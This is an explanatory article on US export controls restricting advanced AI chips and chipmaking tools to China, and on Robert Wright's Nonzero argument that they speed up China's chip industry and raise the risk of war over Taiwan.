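# Robert Wright's Nonzero on US chip export controls against China

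## The export controls and Nonzero's coverage of them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Under these export controls, sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department, which often refuses one. Donald Trump's administration has kept the policy, loosening it in some places and tightening it in others. Robert Wright, an American journalist who publishes the newsletter and podcast *Nonzero*, thinks the policy is a mistake. He argues that the controls speed up China's own chip industry, weaken a deterrent to war over Taiwan, and make it harder for the two countries to agree on governing AI. The strength of those arguments depends partly on what the rules restrict, which has changed several times.

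### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a high-performance processor for training and running AI models. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors. Training a model comes down to a vast number of multiplications and additions, many of which can happen at the same time, and a graphics processor does thousands of them at once where an ordinary processor does a few. One chip is nowhere near enough for a large model, so developers link thousands of them in a data centre. The speed at which chips pass data to one another then matters almost as much as the speed of their arithmetic. (Both speeds turn up in the rules.)

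Nvidia, a California company, designs the AI chips that most developers want, but relies mainly on TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips and depends on a few toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML's lithography machines print the circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells. The Dutch government has withheld permission to export those machines to China since 2019.

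So a Chinese company that wanted top-end AI chips in 2022 had roughly three options: buy Nvidia's, design its own and pay TSMC to make them, or use a Chinese factory, which would be full of foreign machines. All three depended on companies that Washington could reach, directly or indirectly.

### How US rules reach foreign firms

US export controls can bind a factory in Taiwan as well as an American company like Nvidia. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the October 2022 controls apply to American goods and to foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software, or of a plant that relies on them. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

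Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders a batch from TSMC. No American company is a party to the sale, but TSMC's factory runs on American machines and the designers probably used American software, so the chip counts as a direct product of US technology. If it also exceeds the performance threshold in the rules, TSMC needs a US licence to ship it to China. TSMC could ignore this, but it would risk losing the American machines, parts and software it needs to make advanced chips for anyone. The political scientists Farrell and Newman, in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, quote Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export-control system from 2010 to 2017. In Wolf's view, dependence on American equipment puts every such chip "on the planet" under US control.

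Washington has less leverage over the toolmakers themselves, since ASML and Tokyo Electron have a good deal of their own technology. It relied mainly on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, which both did in 2023. Members of Congress still complain about gaps between the three countries' rules.

### The rounds of controls

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the first broad rule. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2022), it added certain chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods. It also added licence requirements for anything destined for supercomputers or chipmaking in China, and extended the controls to more foreign-made items. The restriction on AI chips applied only to chips that met two conditions. A chip's arithmetic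 speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with a slower connection to other chips.

In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping the condition about links. The rule now used the arithmetic measure, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that a buyer couldn't simply assemble many small chips. The main TPP threshold stayed at 4,800, with lower ones for denser chips. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.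 One of the lower thresholds was 2,400, so Nvidia fairly clearly designed the H20 to stay under it. TPP somewhat understates the H20's capability, though, because the chip has plenty of fast memory, which matters a lot for running a trained model.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* lists the December 2024 controls as the second expansion of the 2022 rules. According to Welch and Schneider's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (2024), the main topics were high-bandwidth memory, the foreign direct product rule and the Entity List. High-bandwidth memory is stacked beside the processor and keeps an AI chip from sitting idle while it waits for data. South Korean companies make most of it, which is one reason the rule's foreign reach mattered. BIS added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names those that exporters may not supply without a licence.

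A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it told the company that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

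In December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it reviews H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions. Lawfare notes that the rule also covers the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement puts a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States, so an H200 going from Taiwan to China passes through the United States and is taxed there.

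### The position in December 2026

Permission to sell led to few sales at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them but didn't say why.

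Chinese policy may be part of the explanation. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but AsiaOne reported that the Chinese government restricted imports of the H200 because it wants to depend less on American technology. In November, around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. China's limits on this one chip therefore seem to have been tighter than Washington's in late 2026.

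Elsewhere the American rules got stricter. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent time on one in a country such as Malaysia, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP across a data centre or a group of linked ones, which is about 760 H200s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

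The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips are diverted to China through them. The rule exempts qualifying American companies that operate in those countries. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so US controls still apply to TSMC.

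Congress may soon go further. Three bills are on their way into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December 2026, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) records. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package, and gives their main terms:

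- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sold abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

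None of this was law as of early December, and the terms have been changing. An earlier version banned Blackwell-class chips for two years, according to an item the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted in July, which also mentions significant opposition to all three bills in the tech industry. The bills could fail, as the GAIN AI Act recently did. That act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025 but was dropped from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

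### What the government says the controls are for

In October 2022 BIS said it meant to make it harder for China to buy or produce "certain high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Federal Register notice listed the dangers as "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses". BIS's language in November 2026 was similar, though more dramatic about the technology. BIS (2026) referred to "super intelligence" chips and said it wanted to ensure that "sensitive technologies are not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security".

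In practice the controls affect China's whole AI industry, though read literally the policy is about weapons and repression. A chip that simulates a warhead can also train a chatbot, and no TPP threshold can separate the two uses. Some officials were open about wanting a general lead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Wright (2024), in *Has Biden’s Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?*, describes the goal broadly, as slowing China's progress in AI. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no stake in Wright's argument, likewise describes an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for both military and civilian AI. Any verdict on the policy depends on which goal is used, because controls could keep some chips away from the Chinese military without slowing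 China's overall progress in AI.

### Wright and the non-zero-sum idea

Wright has written about evolution, religion and foreign policy for several decades, and his latest book, *The God Test* (2026), is about AI. The newsletter is named after his book *Nonzero* (2000), whose title comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game such as poker, whatever one player wins the others lose. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose. Wright's example in *Nonzero* is the crew of Apollo 13, the spacecraft damaged in 1970, because either all three astronauts would get home or none would. The book argues that such games explain much of human history, because new technologies keep giving people ways to gain by cooperating with others farther away, and societies grow larger and more complex as they learn to do it.

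Wright sees relations between the United States and China as non-zero-sum. A war between them, or an AI that escaped everyone's control, would be a loss for both, so he asks of any policy whether it makes such shared losses more or less likely. Supporters of the controls tend to start from competition with China. "We are in an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party", Senator Jim Banks says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". The non-zero-sum idea alone doesn't settle whether the controls are good policy, because someone could agree with Wright that both countries would lose from a war and still think that an American lead in chips makes one less likely.

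### A guide to the coverage

Wright usually calls the controls and the contest around them the "chip war". *Nonzero* was covering the subject by March 2023. On 23 August 2024, as the policy's second anniversary approached, Wright assessed it, focusing on Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who oversaw it. *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (Wright, 2025), published on 28 January 2025, combined a short video about Taiwan with a conversation for paying subscribers. In the conversation, Wright and *Nonzero*'s managing editor, Connor Echols, discussed r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had just shaken the US stock market.

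## Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Wright's claim that the controls backfire is mostly about chipmaking tools. In August 2024 he cited Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, who pointed out that before October 2022 Chinese chipmakers could buy the best American, Japanese and Dutch tools, and that this "to some degree held back Chinese toolmakers".

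A factory puts each wafer of silicon through hundreds of steps, and one unreliable machine can ruin the batch. A chipmaker that can buy an etching machine from Lam Research therefore has little reason to risk using a Chinese one. Without a big customer running its machines every day, the Chinese toolmaker never finds out what's wrong with them. If export controls block the Lam machine, the chipmaker has to use the Chinese one, and the toolmaker can learn what to fix.

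Triolo said that "hundreds" of Chinese companies, from toolmakers to suppliers of design software, had worked together more closely since the controls began, with Huawei directing much of the cooperation. Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had already written its own operating system after the first Trump administration cut it off from Google's Android phone software. In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei at the centre of a new push for self-reliance, along with the chip manufacturer SMIC and two toolmakers, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

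Triolo also conceded that "in some sense, of course, the controls have been successful" and that China's chip industry wasn't close to a full recovery. But he complained that the controls had also "massively incentivized" Chinese companies to get round them. So the backfire argument doesn't require the controls to be failing today. They could leave China with much less computing power now, make it self-sufficient sooner, and still benefit the United States overall, if the lead in between is valuable enough. These are separate questions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

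Wright has returned to the argument since. He and Triolo recorded a podcast on it in October 2024, *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?*, and "the chip-control backfire" is among the topics listed for his 2026 interview with Kaiser Kuo, *But China!*.

### Huawei's phone chip and the Ascend 910C

Wright's evidence in 2024 was two Huawei chips. In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres by 2018. The launch was embarrassing for the Biden administration, which had hoped to push Chinese factories back to before the 14-nanometre generation. Raimondo replied that Huawei might not be able to get the chips in quantity.

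The details CSIS reports don't fit well with the claim that the controls backfired. SMIC was selling simple 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, before the controls existed, and had been working on the process behind the Mate 60 chip since early 2020. It also relied on foreign machines. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together couldn't supply even 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. The Mate 60 is good evidence that the controls came late and had gaps, but only weak evidence that they had helped Chinese toolmakers.

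The other chip was the Ascend 910C, an AI chip that Huawei said could rival Nvidia's H100. Wright noted that if Huawei was right, the 910C would easily beat the H20, the best chip Nvidia could then sell to China. The 910C's specifications did come fairly close to the H100's, but McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip about 60 per cent as good in use.

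Huawei's 910C also relied heavily on foreign components. The research group Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory inside. Huawei had bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. None of this was public when Wright was writing, but it means his best example of Chinese progress depended partly on smuggling. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and it has less raw processing power than the 910C.

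### DeepSeek's R1

Eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Wright wrote that it "highlights a fundamental flaw in America's chip war on China", but he reserved his reasons for the subscribers' conversation.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could build an excellent model with limited computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about an eighth as many operations as training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later and scored only slightly higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who argues that Chinese labs found more efficient ways to run attention because they couldn't just add more chips. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. If Burke is right, the controls have backfired in software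 too, though American companies can copy a published method and run it on far more chips.

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so R1 didn't show that China could do without Nvidia. When DeepSeek tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, Epoch AI reports, and it went back to Nvidia.

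DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, and leaves out the earlier research. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". If they're true, some of China's progress came from training on those outputs, which chip controls don't restrict.

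### Whether the controls slow China now

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, has made the most detailed case that the controls work. He multiplies the number of chips a country makes by the power of each one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, he argues that China roughly matches or beats the United States in AI talent, algorithms, data and applications, which leaves hardware as the one big American advantage.

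The figures for 2026 mostly support his view. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. In December 2025, his middle scenario had it producing 400,000 that year and his "aggressive" one 800,000, which is Epoch AI's current estimate. But the aggressive scenario still put Huawei at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure. Huawei's share is so small because Nvidia's chips have improved so quickly.

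Some market figures look far better for China, but Chinese companies can gain market share even during a severe shortage, because Nvidia has mostly left. Forkast reports a Bernstein Research projection that Chinese companies will supply 55 per cent of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17 per cent in 2023, and that capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components. That increase makes the surplus projected for 2028 seem less likely.

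The more serious reply to McGuire is that the shortage may be temporary. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output, which it calls uncertain, shows how much still depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory:

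| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled South Korean memory, stretched by smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

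Finished Nvidia chips also get into China illegally. The Straits Times describes the quantities of the most sophisticated ones as "modest", while Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* calls smuggling "rampant", and nobody has a reliable count. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also counts against the argument that they speed up China's chip industry. Companies wouldn't take the risk if Huawei's chips were good enough, and each smuggled chip slightly reduces the pressure on them to switch to Huawei.

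The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for itself, the gap was more like two months. (CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.)

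In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It beat leading American models on a test of coding front ends, the parts of software that users see. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the frontier on hacking tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) put the potential gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

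The US has a roughly 25-fold advantage in new chips but a lead of perhaps six to nine months in models, partly because a company can train one good model on a small fraction of a country's chips. Serving that model to hundreds of millions of people, or running many copies of it to do research, takes far more chips, and comparisons of the best models don't measure that capacity. The controls have probably slowed China, but more in how much AI it can run than in how good its best model is.

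### Whether China becomes self-sufficient sooner

There is decent evidence, some of it from the US government, that restrictions push Chinese companies to find substitutes. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the company replaced many American chips with its own designs. Wilbur Ross, Trump's commerce secretary, complained in 2020 about Huawei's "indigenization effort". By May 2021 the memory maker YMTC had spent two years trying to remove American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on it full-time.

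China's push for chip self-sufficiency began before October 2022, which complicates Wright's account. CSIS notes that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national security priority after 2018. The October 2022 controls strengthened an existing motive, which earlier American restrictions had done much to create. Nobody knows how many years sooner, if any, China will reach self-sufficiency because of the 2022 controls.

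Huawei's plans for the next few years offer a partial test. SMIC can't get the machines for the finest circuits, so Huawei intends to stack layers of circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This needs machines called hybrid bonders, which the export controls mostly don't cover. If Triolo is right, Chinese companies should keep buying foreign bonders and neglect their own. They are buying them, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonders, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026 without a ban forcing it to. Naura may expect a ban, but even so, leaving a tool uncontrolled no longer seems to be enough to stop Chinese companies from developing their own.

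China's treatment of the H200 supports the same conclusion. McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal to import chips such as the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". But a year after Trump agreed to sell the better H200, Beijing was still restricting imports. That makes it more likely that Beijing really prefers Chinese suppliers and less likely that it was bargaining. This fits Wright's diagnosis, but it also means that the obvious remedy, lifting the controls, might not restore the old dependence.

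McGuire answers that equipment, rather than motivation, limits China's progress. China has succeeded in electric cars and drones, he says, but advanced chips require "the most complicated machines on earth", which it can't buy. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, adds that Chinese carmakers faced Western rivals that had little interest in electric cars, whereas Huawei and SMIC are competing against an industry in which the whole world is investing heavily. Huawei's history supports their argument. By McGuire's account, in 2019 it designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, its next AI chip was substantially worse.

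Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Other parts of the industry are progressing faster. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is on course to raise the number of wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. The controls also push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and those developers find faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia's software improved through years of use by demanding customers. Epoch AI calls this feedback loop "nascent". On an optimistic assumption about memory, it calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's output this year, but at most about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

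### Whether a temporary lead is worth the cost

Triolo said in 2024 that "the biggest losers are US toolmakers". In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he puts the cost of disruption to the world's chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, without a breakdown, and warns that lost revenue will cut into research budgets for a decade. This argument seems stronger for toolmakers than for Nvidia. China used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia can already barely meet American demand.

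Some of the sales that American companies lose go to foreign rivals. Lam Research faces US controls on the machines that etch deep channels through stacked chips, but its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron doesn't, according to Epoch AI. China can then buy the machines from Tokyo Electron instead. To prevent this, Washington presses allies to match its rules, which causes friction. Triolo says the policy dragged Japan and the Netherlands in "unwillingly", and Wright observes that the compromises needed to keep allies cooperating sometimes weaken the policy.

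Whether the lead justifies all this depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive, economically or militarily. If that happens before 2030, the United States will have most of the world's computing power at the time, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 may be acceptable. If it takes until the late 2030s, the lead the controls created may run out too early. Triolo expects very capable AI soon but still opposes the controls, partly because some of their supporters admit that a clear advantage could take a decade to appear. The United States already has that advantage in computing power, but its lead in models is still a matter of months. McGuire himself points out that a lead of that size could easily disappear, since a year's lead would be lost if the United States took a year to put AI into its military systems and China did so almost at once.

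## Whether the controls make conflict more likely

Wright thinks the controls make war with China much more likely, and that increase in risk would outweigh even a valuable lead in chips. The war would be over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own and where TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips. Wright explains the danger most fully in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, a November 2024 conversation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, and more briefly in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a March 2025 post introducing his interview with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks.

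### The Taiwan argument

Wright's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A war over Taiwan would put TSMC's factories out of action, whoever won.
2. Before the controls, China and the West both got AI chips from those factories, so both had a reason to avoid a war.
3. The controls cut China off from most of those chips, while the United States and its allies still get them.
4. China therefore has less to lose from a war than it did, and is more likely to start one.

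Wright gives two reasons for the first premise. American forces might bomb the factories if they were losing, and if China captured them intact, ASML could stop supporting its machines there. In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) agrees that China couldn't keep captured factories running without American and allied supplies, and doubts it could keep TSMC's engineers either. An article in *War on the Rocks* adds that if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a good reason to invade and take the factories.

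Wright imagines Chinese leaders reviewing the case for invading Taiwan every year. American weapons keep arriving on the island, so waiting doesn't make an invasion easier, and the leaders care less each time about what happens to TSMC. China's own chip industry also keeps improving, so a war might even leave China with better AI chips than the West could still make. "You can't argue with the game theory here", Wright told Labenz. He isn't suggesting, at this stage, that China would attack in order to destroy the factories.

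He also complained that he never heard the argument from the foreign policy establishment, and that Triolo was the first person he had found who had written about it. But Hsu (2022) made it two months after the controls began, warning that cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could "leave China with nothing to lose by invading". By August 2025, analysts at two well-known Washington research centres had made a more cautious version of it in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

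### When the factories become the target

The March 2025 post takes the argument further. Many people in the AI industry expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will lead quickly to superintelligence, which would far exceed them in nearly every field. If that's right, a country a few months ahead could come to dominate all others. Chinese leaders who believed this and expected the United States to get there first might attack Taiwan to stop the supply of chips.

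Wright took this from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country would probably sabotage a rival's AI projects before letting the rival gain that kind of power. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. They also note that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than China's. All three support the chip controls, according to Wright, and they propose building chip factories at home to address the Taiwan problem.

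In April 2026 Wright used the same reasoning against McGuire, who had called in the Financial Times for tighter controls to maximise the American lead. Wright argues in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (2026) that China will have more reason to strike first if the lead lasts or grows while AI approaches decisive power. He told the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws* (2026) that it doesn't matter whether superintelligence would confer such power, as long as both governments believe it would.

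An attack on TSMC would stop the supply of new chips, but American data centres would keep the ones they already had. If superintelligence were only months away, China would have to target the data centres. Destroying the factories makes sense only if Chinese leaders see the danger coming a few years ahead, and it isn't clear that they do. Labenz passed on a question from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why TSMC would still be there if the Chinese government believed what Western AI leaders believe about the arrival of AGI. Mowshowitz's answer was that Chinese leaders don't yet believe it in their gut.

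Wright suspected that Beijing was only starting to take the idea seriously, and pointed out that an invasion would have many other downsides. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick likewise think Beijing may regard talk of AGI as hype, since it seems to care more about applying AI in areas such as robotics, but they worry about what happens if it changes its mind.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think fear of a rival's superintelligence has to lead to war. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a country that could soon dominate the others through AI wouldn't try to, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centres if not. The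 paper proposes measures to make this arrangement more stable, such as keeping data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

Wright doubts that MAIM would be stable even with such measures. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, but a large training run could be a bid for dominance or just the next version of a chatbot. MAIM would work only if each government could reliably tell when the other felt threatened, and Wright thinks the United States is "historically very bad" at this. His example is the chip controls, which may look much more menacing in Beijing than in Washington.

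Other critics have similar doubts. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists unclear red lines, poor visibility into rivals' projects and the difficulty of knowing who carried out an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the threat might not deter a country at all if it could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does consider deterrence a promising way to slow a race, but it warns that if companies made their AI projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left.

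In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They say the urge to sabotage would exist anyway, so governments should manage it. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it does little to justify the chip controls. If the urge to strike comes from falling too far behind, a policy designed to keep China behind makes that urge stronger.

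### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 60 and expect the harm to them from a war to be 80, counting casualties, sanctions and everything else apart from chips. Losing full access to TSMC's chips would add another 30 to the harm.

| Situation | Gain from war | Other costs | Chips China loses | Value of denying chips to the US | Net |
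|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to chips | 60 | −80 | −30 | 0 | −50 |
| A tenth of the access left | 60 | −80 | −3 | 0 | −23 |
| The same, with superintelligence thought to be near | 60 | −80 | −3 | 30 | +7 |

The controls raise the net value of war from −50 to −23, so war is still a bad idea, but less bad. It becomes attractive only in the last row, where Chinese leaders value stopping the flow of chips to the United States at 30.

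On Wright's premises, China's net payoff from war must rise if China valued the chips and now has fewer of them to lose. In the example it rises by 27, whatever the gain from war and the other costs are. Whether that is enough to make war worthwhile depends on those other numbers. If the other costs are 200 instead of 80, the three results are −170, −143 and −113, and no sensible government would invade in any of them. If they are only 50, the controls alone raise the net from −20 to +7, without any fear of superintelligence. The result depends just as much on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. If they see only a one-in-ten chance that it will prove decisive, denying chips to the United States is worth 3 rather than 30, and with other costs of 80 the last row comes to −20.

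Wright is right that it's hard to argue with the game theory, but it shows only whether the controls raise or lower the risk of conflict. Estimating by how much requires evidence about China.

### How much China still has to lose

"A tenth of the access left" is too low for chips in general. The controls cover AI chips and a few other categories, and China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, about a third of its total supply according to Asia Times. When Labenz raised the chips used in cars, Wright replied that many of them are low-performance, which matter less to his argument. Those chips would still matter to China in a war.

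The historian Chris Miller says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology* that Taiwan has 31 per cent of the world's capacity for the simpler processors used in cars and household goods, compared with China's 23 per cent. Manufacturers can't easily swap one chip for another. During the shortage of 2020 and 2021, carmakers had to park thousands of nearly finished cars while waiting for a single missing part. If China still has two-thirds of the chip access it cares about, the second row of the example comes to −40 instead of −23.

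China still has some access to AI chips. Its companies have bought some H200s under licence, smuggled others and rented time on chips abroad. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, so each one gives China a small reason to keep TSMC's factories open. Wright accounts for smuggling but not for renting, which the November 2026 rule restricts. If his argument is right, that rule made war slightly more likely. But Beijing's own limits on the H200 suggest that it values American-designed chips less than Wright assumes, so lifting the controls might restore only part of the old deterrent.

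A war would probably do China much more harm in other ways than through the loss of chips. Wright concedes to Labenz that China would face "a boatload of sanctions" and has many geopolitical reasons to hesitate. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick question whether the Chinese military is ready, given its corruption scandals and lack of combat experience, and they expect politics to remain the main factor in any decision about Taiwan. Wright also says China hasn't invaded or bombed another country since 1979, which suggests that something other than AI chips has been restraining it.

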